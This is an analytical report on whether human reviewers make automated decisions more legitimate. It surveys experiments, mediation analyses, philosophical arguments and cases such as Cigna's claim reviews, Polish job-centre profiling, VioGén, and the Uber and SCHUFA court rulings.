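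Reasons mattered more than a signature. In one version of the daycare letter, the authority explained that the centres the mother had chosen had no free places. Reasons specific to the case, like this one, raised the rating of an automated refusal by about 1.2 points, twice as much as a signature did. The researchers estimated that an automated letter with such reasons scored 0.64 points higher than a signed letter with none, and about 0.3 points higher than a signed letter that gave only the general rule. An applicant might reasonably feel taken more seriously by an office that explains its decision than by an official who merely signs it.

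Even a sentence stating only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations added 0.40 points to the score for the signed letter and 0.30 for the automated one. So part of the gain comes from appearing to give an explanation, which an organisation can do without considering the case. The reasons in the experiment were also simple, such as a daycare centre being full. Software that combines hundreds of weak signals may have no reason that clear.

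Reasons can also make people feel less respected if they are about someone else. Binns and colleagues asked 65 people to compare four explanations for the same refusal. Participants gave poor ratings to the one that cited a similar earlier customer who had, for example, gone on to have a car accident. One interviewee complained that in such comparisons the applicant "isn't the same person". Another 260 people each saw only one kind of explanation and generally rated the different kinds much the same, so an applicant who receives a single letter may not notice the problem.

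There is less evidence on being heard. In a study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students rated a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if it was too late to change anything. Henning and Langenbach cite *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), in which Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that a right to a hearing made automated decisions seem fairer. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, even an appeal to a new person left the applicant with little voice, but that person looked only at the original information, so the appeal was not much of a hearing.

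Whether people need a human listener may depend on the kind of case. *Consumers in the Age of AI*, Yalcin's 2022 dissertation, reports two experiments in which people trusted algorithmic judges less than human ones, especially in emotionally complex cases. A parent in a custody dispute may want the judge to understand what losing a child would mean, while a driver contesting a parking fine may only want someone to check the photograph.

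### Reviewers whom nobody meets

Most reviewers never meet the person whose case they check. A credit officer may spend half an hour or ten seconds on an applicant's score and file, and he will receive the same letter either way. Her attention can't make him feel respected unless he sees some sign of it. The best sign would be a reason that only someone who had read his file could give, such as that she had considered his new job but it started too recently to count. Telling him that "a member of staff has reviewed your application" would be a weaker sign, because it would also be true of a ten-second review.

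An organisation that doesn't say who made a decision may do better than one that says it used software with a reviewer. In another of Yalcin and colleagues' studies, customers who did not know who had made the decision assumed it was a human, so a company that doesn't mention its software could receive the goodwill people give to human decisions. EU law limits this by requiring organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions with significant effects, but that duty may not apply if a reviewer plays a meaningful part.

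### Must respect come from a person?

Philosophers who defend human decision-makers mostly care whether people are respected, rather than whether they feel respected. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), Stephen Darwall distinguishes appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's merits, from recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. Yalcin's accepted customers seem to have enjoyed appraisal respect. A bank need not admire an applicant it refuses, but on Darwall's account it still owes him recognition respect.

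One argument for a human decision-maker is that even a correct refusal can wrong an applicant if nobody attended to him. Software that predicts whether a man will repay a loan uses his income and debts, and nothing in its calculation depends on his being a person rather than a company. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a related point about courts. He argues that applying a rule to a human being is unlike deciding what to do about a dangerous animal or a ruined house, because a human being has a point of view that the court should attend to.

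Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reason for human judgement in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They think people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A human judge could one day stand trial, but software could never be in the defendant's place, however well it judged. This argument would favour a human even if she were no more attentive than the machine. It is less convincing for a benefits office, where the official may be very unlikely ever to need the benefit.

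Darwall's and Waldron's ideas support human review only when the reviewer considers the person. A reviewer who approves every output without reading the file gives the applicant no more recognition than the software did, and may insult them by pretending to have considered their case. Critics can also argue that the people who design a system can show recognition in advance. A hospital can treat patients as equals by putting them on a waiting list for kidneys, without anyone deliberating about each patient's humanity. An office that keeps accurate records, writes clearly and lets claimants answer before it decides has also taken them seriously, even if software makes the final calculation.

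Human attention can itself be degrading, as it could be for the Irula applicants when officials asked them for bribes. Some of Bankins and colleagues' participants worried that managers would play favourites, and one thought the algorithm was respectful because it "takes no personal traits into account". People who have to describe their debts or illness to get help may prefer to tell a machine. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), a study of psychological advice, cites findings that patients may disclose more when they know they are talking to software.

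Automated replies can also be more courteous than those of busy professionals. In one comparison of answers to 195 online health questions, healthcare professionals preferred the chatbot's reply to the doctor's in 78.6% of evaluations, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026). The chatbot's replies were much longer, which the evaluators may have taken as a sign of care. A review of such studies found that AI replies were generally rated as more empathetic, but most of the studies used only written text, and the raters were often not the patients themselves.

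But people also care whether a human wrote the words. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues found that the same AI-written replies seemed more empathic and supportive when participants thought a human had written them. The philosopher Kreitmair explains why this preference might be reasonable by distinguishing the expression of empathy from reciprocal recognition, in which each side acknowledges the other and the professional takes on responsibilities towards the patient. A chatbot can tell a woman it is sorry to hear about her miscarriage without taking on any responsibilities towards her.

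Defenders of human judgement must explain what a claimant loses when a machine sends him the same polite, accurate letter that an attentive official would have sent. They can answer that people can be wronged without knowing it, as when a friend mocks them behind their back. This reply is coherent, but it means the wrong doesn't depend on how claimants feel. An office that wanted to avoid wronging people in this way would have to make sure that reviewers really read the files, even if surveys showed that a signature alone satisfied claimants just as well.

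## Which beliefs explain the gain in legitimacy?

An applicant may believe that reviewers catch errors and still accept a reviewed decision for another reason, such as a feeling that the bank took him seriously. Asking him won't settle which reason mattered, because people often misjudge what influenced them. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the reason through mediation analysis. They ask people to rate the decision-maker and the fairness of the decision, then estimate how much of the gain in perceived fairness is explained by a particular belief.

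### How mediation analysis works

Suppose 1,000 people read about a refused loan. Half read that software decided alone, and the other half read that a loan officer reviewed the software's decision. Everyone rates the decision's accuracy and fairness from 1 to 7. The analysis then has three steps.

1. Compare the average fairness ratings of the two groups. If they are 4 without the officer and 5 with her, her total effect is 1 point.
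2. Compare the average accuracy ratings. Say the officer raises them by 0.8 points.
3. Among people who read the same version, see how fairness ratings change with accuracy ratings. Say that each extra point of accuracy goes with 0.5 points of fairness.

Multiplying the last two numbers gives the indirect effect, 0.4, which is the part of the gain that seems to come from the change in perceived accuracy. The other 0.6 is the direct effect. In general, total effect = direct effect + (effect on the belief × slope of fairness on the belief). Here a researcher would report that perceived accuracy explains 40% of the gain.

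People were randomly assigned to read about the officer, so the first two steps measure her effect. But their beliefs about the decision's accuracy were not randomly assigned, so the third step is only a correlation. Someone who likes the idea of an officer may rate the decision higher on every measure.

This can produce an indirect effect even when the belief has no effect on legitimacy. For example, the officer might only make people feel more positive, by 1 point on average, and both ratings might simply reflect this feeling plus random error. If the error varies as much between people as the feeling does, the slope in the third step will be 0.5. The officer raises accuracy ratings by 1 point, so the indirect effect is 0.5, half of the total gain.

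People may also conclude that a refusal was accurate because they find it fair, rather than the reverse. Jason Colquitt and Jessica Rodell found that employees' views of a manager's trustworthiness and fairness influenced each other, as Yurrita and colleagues note. Zheng et al. (2023) raise a related problem in *When does competence matter*. People tend to presume good things about members of their own organisation or society, so their ratings of someone's different qualities rise together.

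### Four degrees of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested how much of the benefit of human involvement comes from perceived accuracy. They randomly assigned 1,598 American workers on Mechanical Turk to one of four arrangements for public decisions:

- Human alone: an official studied the case and decided.
- Strong involvement: an algorithm assessed the case, but the official always did her own analysis as well before deciding.
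- Weak involvement: the official usually relied on the algorithm alone and did her own analysis only in some cases, though she kept the power to decide.
- Full automation: the algorithm decided, and the official could not override it.

Each participant read about the same arrangement in three settings, in random order. The police predicted where violent assaults would happen and decided whether to search everyone in a small area. A school admissions board estimated whether an applicant would graduate. An immigration officer matched refugees to places where they were likely to find work. For each setting, participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the procedure was and then how accurate the prediction would be.

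| Arrangement | Fairness, all settings | Police | School | Refugees | Accuracy, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Strong involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Weak involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
| Full automation | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

Overall, strong human involvement scored significantly higher than every other arrangement, and full automation scored significantly lower than every other. Weak involvement did about as well as a human alone. The gaps were modest, with the largest (0.56 points) about a third of a standard deviation, and participants rated every arrangement above the scale's midpoint of 4.

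The police results show that people do not value a human decision-maker in every setting. An officer alone scored the same as an algorithm alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think this may reflect distrust of the American police after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. An officer who worked with an algorithm scored half a point higher than either. Some participants may have wanted the algorithm to check the officer, whereas people usually think of human review as a check on the algorithm.

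In the school setting, the board interviewed the applicant in every version, even the fully automated one. That version still scored 0.45 points lower than the one in which the board decided alone. So letting the applicant talk to people did not make up for having an algorithm decide, perhaps because the people who listened could not act on what they heard.

Perceived accuracy helped explain the advantage of strong human involvement over a human alone, but not the disadvantage of full automation. Participants who rated a prediction one point more accurate rated the procedure 0.60 points fairer. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for this, the advantage of strong involvement fell from 0.25 to 0.11 points. The disadvantage of full automation hardly changed, from 0.25 to 0.21, because participants thought a human alone and an algorithm alone were about equally accurate. In a formal mediation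 analysis, perceived accuracy accounted for much of the benefit of strong involvement but had no significant indirect effect for full automation.

These comparisons all use an official who works without software as the baseline. Measuring what a reviewer adds to an automated decision requires full automation as the baseline, which the regression results allow. Strong involvement, where a reviewer analyses every case, was rated 0.50 points fairer than full automation, and the gap was still 0.32 points after adjusting for perceived accuracy. Perceived accuracy therefore accounts for a little over a third of the gain. Weak involvement added only 0.20 points, and about half of that remained after the adjustment.

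The true share could be smaller. Participants rated fairness first, so some may have chosen an accuracy rating to match. The four arrangements and the order of the settings explained only 2% of the variation in fairness ratings. Adding the settings and participants' backgrounds raised this to 18%, and adding accuracy ratings raised it to 52%. The two ratings thus moved together mostly for reasons unrelated to the arrangement. For example, Black participants gave higher ratings than others for both accuracy (5.65 against 4.75) and fairness. They may have trusted the predictions more, but some people give high ratings whatever the question. If many participants did so, the slope of 0.60 is too steep and the analysis overstates how much accuracy explains.

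The share could also be larger. A single question measures a belief imprecisely, which tends to make the belief's effect look smaller than it is. The question was also about the accuracy of a prediction, so it may have missed people who expected a reviewer to catch other kinds of mistake, such as an old address in a file.

Accuracy does not fully explain the dislike of full automation, and the rest has many possible causes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a suggestion by Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss that people may think algorithms are accurate but also that they make it easier to discriminate against minorities. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), a review of why people reject algorithms, lists others, including a wish for control, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by a machine, and a preference for the status quo. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach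 measured none of these. For the fully automated version, they also told participants that the official could not override the algorithm, so participants may have disliked the loss of her power to show mercy or to answer for the outcome as much as her absence.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

After interviewing holiday hosts, Yurrita and colleagues ran an experiment that measured three beliefs. They recruited 223 people in richer countries through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Everyone read about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI assessed a reported home and the owner got a warning letter based on its output. In the other, an official looked at the AI's output and used her own judgement to decide whether to send the warning. Within each version, the researchers also varied the type of model and the source of its data.

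Participants then rated the decision-maker on a scale from −3 to 3. Six statements covered ability, five covered benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) and six covered integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Finally, participants answered one question about how fair the process was.

The official raised the fairness rating by 1.25 points, a much larger gain than in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. The same team had found no effect when a bank employee only oversaw the software's loan decisions. They suggest that the official had an effect this time because the arrangement was advisory, but they also changed the setting and the questions, so the comparison does not prove this explanation. Participants rated fairness just after answering 17 questions about the decision-maker, which may have made them think more about the official.

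The official improved ratings of all three qualities, though the team had not planned the test for integrity in advance. Benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49, which is still below the midpoint, so on average participants found the process less uncaring but not caring. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that the rating stayed low because people can't take their business elsewhere when they deal with a city, and because a warning may have seemed harsh whoever sent it.

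A regression then estimated how strongly each belief was associated with fairness when the other two stayed the same. Each extra point of ability was associated with 0.42 more points of fairness, and each extra point of integrity with 0.63. Benevolence had no significant association with fairness. The numbers and the questions are not enough to conclude that people accept an official's decision because she is competent and principled, and that her kindness makes no difference.

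Yurrita and colleagues ran a separate mediation analysis for ability and for integrity:

| Belief | Slope when analysed separately | Slope with all three beliefs together | Indirect effect when analysed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.77) |
| Integrity | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.23 (0.94 to 1.51) |

The total gain was 1.25 points. In separate analyses, ability seems to explain 112% of it and integrity 98%, which would add up to 2.63 points, more than twice the gain. The sum is too large because people who thought the decision-maker was able also tended to think it had integrity, so each analysis attributes to one belief the effect it shares with the other. That is also why both slopes fall by almost half when the regression includes all three beliefs.

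As a rough correction, dividing each indirect effect by its slope suggests that the official raised perceived ability by about 1.75 points and perceived integrity by about 1.14. Multiplying these by the smaller slopes gives about 0.7 points of fairness for each. The two beliefs may therefore matter about equally, but the two estimates still add up to slightly more than the total gain, and the calculation relies on the same correlations as before.

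### What the three scales measured

The ability ratings combine two of the beliefs that this report tries to separate. The six statements that people rated come from *The automation of leadership functions* (Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel), which describes an experiment in which 333 workers judged human and computer leaders. The statements cover the capacity to process data and the ability to adapt to changing conditions. A reviewer needs something like the first to catch errors and something like the second to weigh a person's circumstances.

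Most of the holiday hosts had praised the AI's capacity to process data, so people probably did not rate an official higher on that. Her advantage in ability may have come largely from adaptability, which would mean that people valued her for handling unusual cases flexibly as well as for being right. The published averages do not separate adaptability from the rest of ability. In the interviews, Yurrita and colleagues had also counted remarks about the "shades" of a case under benevolence. The belief that a reviewer weighs circumstances could therefore have raised either rating, so we can conclude little about that belief from the finding that ability mattered and benevolence did not.

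The link between integrity and fairness has a different problem, because it comes partly from asking the same question in two ways. The integrity statements come from a scale that Roger Mayer and James Davis published in 1999 for rating a company's top managers. In their original wording, they describe managers who have a strong sense of justice and try hard to be fair. Anyone who agrees with them will probably also call the process fair.

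Integrity ratings also depended on how much participants agreed with the city's rental policy, which the decision-maker did not control. Each additional point of agreement went with an integrity rating 0.25 points higher. Participants who agreed more also rated the process fairer, and a mediation analysis linked that difference to integrity. But liking a policy is no evidence that the official or AI enforcing it is honest. Participants who were happy with the policy seem to have given better ratings to whoever carried it out.

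The benevolence scale was the experiment's closest measure of mercy and respect. One of Mayer and Davis's original statements is about managers going out of their way to help. Participants may have thought this a strange thing to expect from someone enforcing a rental law, so the result may not apply to a benefits office. The story was also about another person, and someone hoping for leniency for himself may care more about an official's goodwill than an onlooker does. Finally, benevolence may matter but show no separate link in the regression because it overlaps with the other two beliefs.

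None of the scales was about accountability. An official can be able, kind and principled without having to answer for anything.

### The same assessments under two names

If people preferred human decisions only because they expected them to be more accurate, the preference should disappear when a human and an algorithm have the same record. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) tested this with 179 experienced American Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant saw ten loan applicants and a prediction of whether each would repay. Some were told that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had. The analyst and the model had the same record, and participants learned after each prediction whether the applicant had repaid.

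Both the analyst and the model were wrong about four of the ten applicants, predicting that they probably wouldn't repay their loans when all four did. These applicants were two men and two women in one version, and all women in the other.

At the end, participants rated the model less fair than the analyst by 0.33 standard deviations, though the two made identical predictions. They also rated it harder to understand, by 0.41, and were less willing to have their own bank use it, by 0.53. Mok and colleagues conclude that people judge the assessor as well as its results.

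Participants rated the model 0.27 standard deviations less accurate than the analyst, even though they had seen both make the same six correct predictions and four mistakes. Part of the gap in fairness may have come from this misperception, and the study did not estimate how much of the gap would remain if people believed the two were equally accurate.

The misperception matters for the other two experiments. Changing a name was enough to change how accurate people thought a set of predictions had been, so ratings of accuracy depend partly on people's attitude to whoever made the decision. An analysis that treats these ratings as a cause of that attitude will overstate their importance. The estimate of a little over a third from Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's data is therefore probably too high.

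Before the first mistake, participants rated the model and the analyst similarly, with differences of at most 0.13 standard deviations, none of them significant. After it, they rated the analyst higher. The gap was wider when the mistakes all affected women, and participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model. Among the classifiable written comments, 25% of those about the analyst contained praise, compared with 6% of those about the model. Two participants who saw the analyst wrongly doubt only women still called the analyst fair.

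Sunstein and Gaffe also list harsher reactions to algorithms' mistakes among the causes of algorithm aversion. If people also forgive an automated decision's mistakes more readily when a person has reviewed it, a reviewer might make the decision seem more legitimate without catching any of the software's errors. None of the five beliefs describes this effect. Mok and colleagues did not test it on reviewers, since their analyst and model each worked alone, and their sample was small. If this effect exists, a bank that added an officer after a scandal over wrong refusals could benefit from it while its error rate stayed the same.

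### What nobody has compared

These experiments cover the five beliefs very unevenly.

| Belief about the reviewer | Closest measure | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Catches errors | Perceived accuracy; part of the ability scale | Accounts for at most some of the gain |
| Weighs circumstances | Adaptability, within the ability scale | Mixed with other kinds of competence |
| Shows mercy, or is open to persuasion | Benevolence | Rose with an official, but had no separate link with fairness |
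| Answers for the outcome | None | Not measured |
| Treats the person with respect | Benevolence, loosely | Mixed with kindness |

Of the five beliefs, only perceived accuracy has its own measure. No published experiment appears to have compared accountability with the other four, or to have separated respect from mercy. Jauernig and colleagues' experiment with paid workers comes closest to isolating mercy, because the preference for a human disappeared when changing the rule became expensive for the human. But it measured whom people chose, not whether they thought a decision was legitimate, and it did not vary accuracy or accountability.

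Changing the facts behind each belief would work better than improving the questionnaires. Better questionnaires would not solve the problem, since people who feel well disposed would still give high marks on every scale. Zheng et al. did something similar in research on trust, varying a person's competence and character separately.

An experiment on reviewers could ask participants to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan. Half would read that software decided alone, and half that an officer decided on the software's advice. Some participants would learn nothing else, and the difference in perceived legitimacy between their two versions would give the whole gain from adding the officer. Other groups would also learn one fact that made the officer and the software equal in one respect.

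| Belief tested | Fact stated in both versions |
|---|---|
| Catches errors | Audits found that 5 in 100 decisions are wrong |
| Weighs circumstances | Applicants can report facts missing from their file, and the decision takes them into account |
| Shows mercy, or is open to persuasion | The bank's rules allow no exceptions |
| Answers for the outcome | A named manager must explain each refusal and pay for mistakes |
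| Treats the person with respect | Every applicant gets a courteous letter about their own case |

Suppose the officer raises legitimacy by 1 point when participants learn nothing else, and by 0.6 points when they learn that the error rate is the same with or without her. The belief that she reduces errors would then account for 0.4 points. Participants would be randomly assigned to learn each fact, so this estimate would not rely on a correlation between two ratings.

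One more group would learn all five facts. If the officer still made the decision seem more legitimate, the remaining gain would have to come from something else, such as the mere presence of a human, familiarity, or greater readiness to forgive a person. Comparing this group with the others would show how far the beliefs overlap. A rule without exceptions, for instance, may make the officer seem powerless as well as strict, so the five separate reductions could add up to more than the whole gain.

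The researchers would have to check that participants believed the facts, since Mok and colleagues' participants misjudged a record they had seen themselves. These checks should come after the questions about legitimacy, so that they don't influence the answers. The legitimacy questions should cover more than fairness.

Cost may be one reason why nobody has done this. The design has seven conditions (no extra fact, each of the five facts, and all five together), with two versions of each, so it needs 14 groups. If a reviewer adds about 0.5 points, as strong involvement did in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, and one belief accounts for half of that, an experiment would need about 1,200 people per group, or nearly 17,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the belief's effect. This assumes a standard deviation of 1.55, the figure Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used in their own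 calculations. If the gain were as large as in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment and one belief accounted for 0.5 points of it, about 300 people per group would be enough, or 4,200 in total, which is fewer than the 5,000 Americans in the RAND survey about challenging decisions.

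## What can reviewers do in working systems?

Researchers can tell participants that an officer studies every case, but in a working office that depends on how much time she has for each file, what information she can see, whether she may change the result and how much trouble a change causes her.

A 2023 investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong for The Capitol Forum and ProPublica described how the American health insurer Cigna refused some claims. Software checked whether Cigna accepted each test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis and sent mismatches to a company doctor, who signed the refusals. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software speeds up payment for routine services and does not deny anyone care, because the check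 comes after the treatment.

The Cigna doctors had the training to question the software's result, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's file. They might have refused most of the same claims after a careful look, but nobody could tell this from the reviews they did.

Even people who want to check properly struggle without enough time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, or concentrating on borderline grades. Some also preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable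 to grade, which are not necessarily the ones with mistakes.

### When overriding costs more than agreeing

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A caseworker interviewed each person and answered 16 of the 24 questions on a form, and the software filled in the rest from its records. It then scored the answers with a secret formula and recommended a profile. The caseworker made the final choice and had to justify it only if she rejected the recommendation.

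Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), found that staff corrected fewer than 4% of unemployed people's profiles. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reported that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile, and that 33% of unemployed people were in the third profile, which gave them no right to the regular job programmes.

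The 4% understates how much influence the caseworkers had. Some of them changed the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted, which left no override on record. A caseworker could do this to help someone she sympathized with or to harm someone she disliked, and an auditor who counted overrides would see neither.

Caseworkers could not correct the system's main problem by reviewing individual files. The law required job centres to offer help that suited each person's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 20% of people would fall into the first profile, 60% into the second and 20% into the third. It had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. A caseworker who thought the software had put a woman in the wrong profile was therefore disagreeing with a decision about how to share out money as well as with her assessment. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal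 ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set out the data it collected in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute. The government withdrew the scheme the next year.

*How context matters* (2025), an article on the Polish system, criticises earlier research for focusing on the mental limitations that make people rely on software too much. It argues that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also affect how well staff can oversee the software. For example, training caseworkers to resist automation bias would not have removed the extra paperwork they faced for disagreeing with the software.

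### What a 95% acceptance rate shows

When Spanish police receive a report of domestic violence, they ask the woman a series of questions, and a system called VioGén turns her answers into a risk score. The score determines her protection, from occasional discreet police checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officers can raise the score by hand if they think she is in more danger.

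AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same percentage. Officials also gave that figure to the New York Times for an investigation that The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). All three sources may be repeating one old finding.

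A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If software is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would accept its output 95% of the time. The rate is suspicious only if the software is wrong more often than reviewers change its output, or if they change the wrong cases.

The evidence on VioGén's errors is worrying but incomplete. Spain's Interior Ministry says that about 8% of women with a negligible risk score and 14% of those with a low score reported being harmed again. Some of these scores may have been reasonable, since some women at low risk will still be harmed. In a judicial review of 98 women killed by a partner or former partner after an assessment, 55 had a negligible or low score. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all assessed women had such scores. Women with high scores also got more protection, which may have saved some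 of them.

But leaving a score too low, which may leave a woman in danger, is much worse than raising one unnecessarily, which wastes police time. Officers who took this into account would raise many scores that later turned out to be right, and so would accept fewer scores than the software got right.

Women could point out errors themselves, but according to Eticas only 35% know their score. Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times since 2018, and reverse-engineered the system after the ministry took no action. Spain has since overhauled the programme (Spain in English, *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence*, 2025), so these figures describe an earlier version.

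### Green's case against relying on reviewers

These cases are close to what *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) would lead one to expect. The paper collects 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorts them by what they require.

| Requirement | Documents (of 41) | Example | Green's objection |
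|---|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions, or extra protections for them | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a nominal reviewer |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make high-impact federal decisions | People tend to override software in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual remedies have not worked well |

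The usual remedies include explaining the software's output to reviewers and telling them to consider all the relevant information. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. He also cites evidence from working systems, such as London police judging a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

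He thinks the job is close to impossible. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to say when the software is wrong. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly if the reviewer can't see how the software reached it.

The aims also conflict, because agencies want software for its consistency and reviewers for their flexibility. Green's example is the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge saw his score from a risk tool called COMPAS before sentencing him. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, since scores can only improve sentencing by changing some sentences.

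Green's other main objection is that a reviewer can make bad software seem acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if an agency expects its staff to override a tool very often, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

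The argument that reviewers have an impossible job is weaker when the reviewer knows something the software does not, as a caseworker may after an interview. No agency can make its software free of mistakes, so some people will always need someone to reopen their case.

Green does not want to leave these decisions to software alone. He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this document. The Polish ministry, which kept its formula secret until a court treated it as public information, would have had to defend the 20–60–20 split before any job centre used it. But public approval protects people less when the public dislikes them. The ministry had portrayed unemployed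 people as fraudsters who would manipulate the results if they knew the formula, and voters might have agreed.

### Where review has worked

Green briefly mentions the Allegheny County call screeners, who resisted faulty child protection scores. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues later studied four years of the screeners' decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20% if the county had followed the tool alone, but it was 9% with the screeners' decisions.

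A smaller gap shows that the screeners influenced the result, but it does not prove that they made better decisions, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if every decision were right. In interviews, the screeners described considering the whole situation and adjusting for things the tool handled badly. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues found that the screeners' reliance on the tool also depended on organisational pressures and incentives, even though they had a lot of information that the tool lacked.

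Appeals also seem to work for those who use them. A 2018 review by the inspector general of the US health department looked at private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older people. It found that when patients or their doctors appealed between 2014 and 2016, the insurers reversed 75% of their own refusals. Many of these refusals had probably not involved software, but the reviewers on appeal could approve payment and often did.

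But only 1% of refusals led to an appeal, so 1,000 refusals would produce 10 appeals and 7 or 8 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the insurers were probably right much more often about the other 990. Even if only 10% of those refusals were wrong, 99 patients would have gone without something they were entitled to, about 13 for every patient the appeals helped.

### When a reviewer's part is too small to count

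Since Green wrote, European courts have made it harder to escape the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer.

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers, and two employees of its risk team had to agree before it closed a driver's account. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the ruling. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 4 April 2023. Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but nobody had heard the drivers' side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

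According to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), where a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer works, the appeal court found that Uber's reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. Uber lost on this point because it could not show what its reviewers had done. To prove that its reviewers do real work, a company would need records, such as how often they contact people and how often they change the result.

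A later case concerned decisions with no reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and sometimes permanently for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million* reports Uber's response that it never automated permanent deactivations and that the suspensions were usually brief. Uber plans to appeal.

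A human can also be only nominally in charge when a bank relies on a credit score that another company calculates. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA kept most of the details secret and argued that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

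The German judges who referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low, and the court relied on that finding. The court also wanted to close a gap in the law. The bank's employees could not explain the score because they did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have had to explain it to the applicant.

The ruling does not specify how strongly a bank has to rely on a score. If a bank refuses 99 out of 100 applicants with low scores, its employees clearly play too small a part. It is less clear how a court should judge a bank that refuses 70 of them after an employee has looked at each person's savings. The ruling is about how much the bank relies on the score, while the Amsterdam ruling was about what the reviewers did. An employee could study every file for ten minutes and still follow a very accurate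 score nearly every time. She would probably satisfy the Amsterdam court, but the bank might be drawing strongly on the score.

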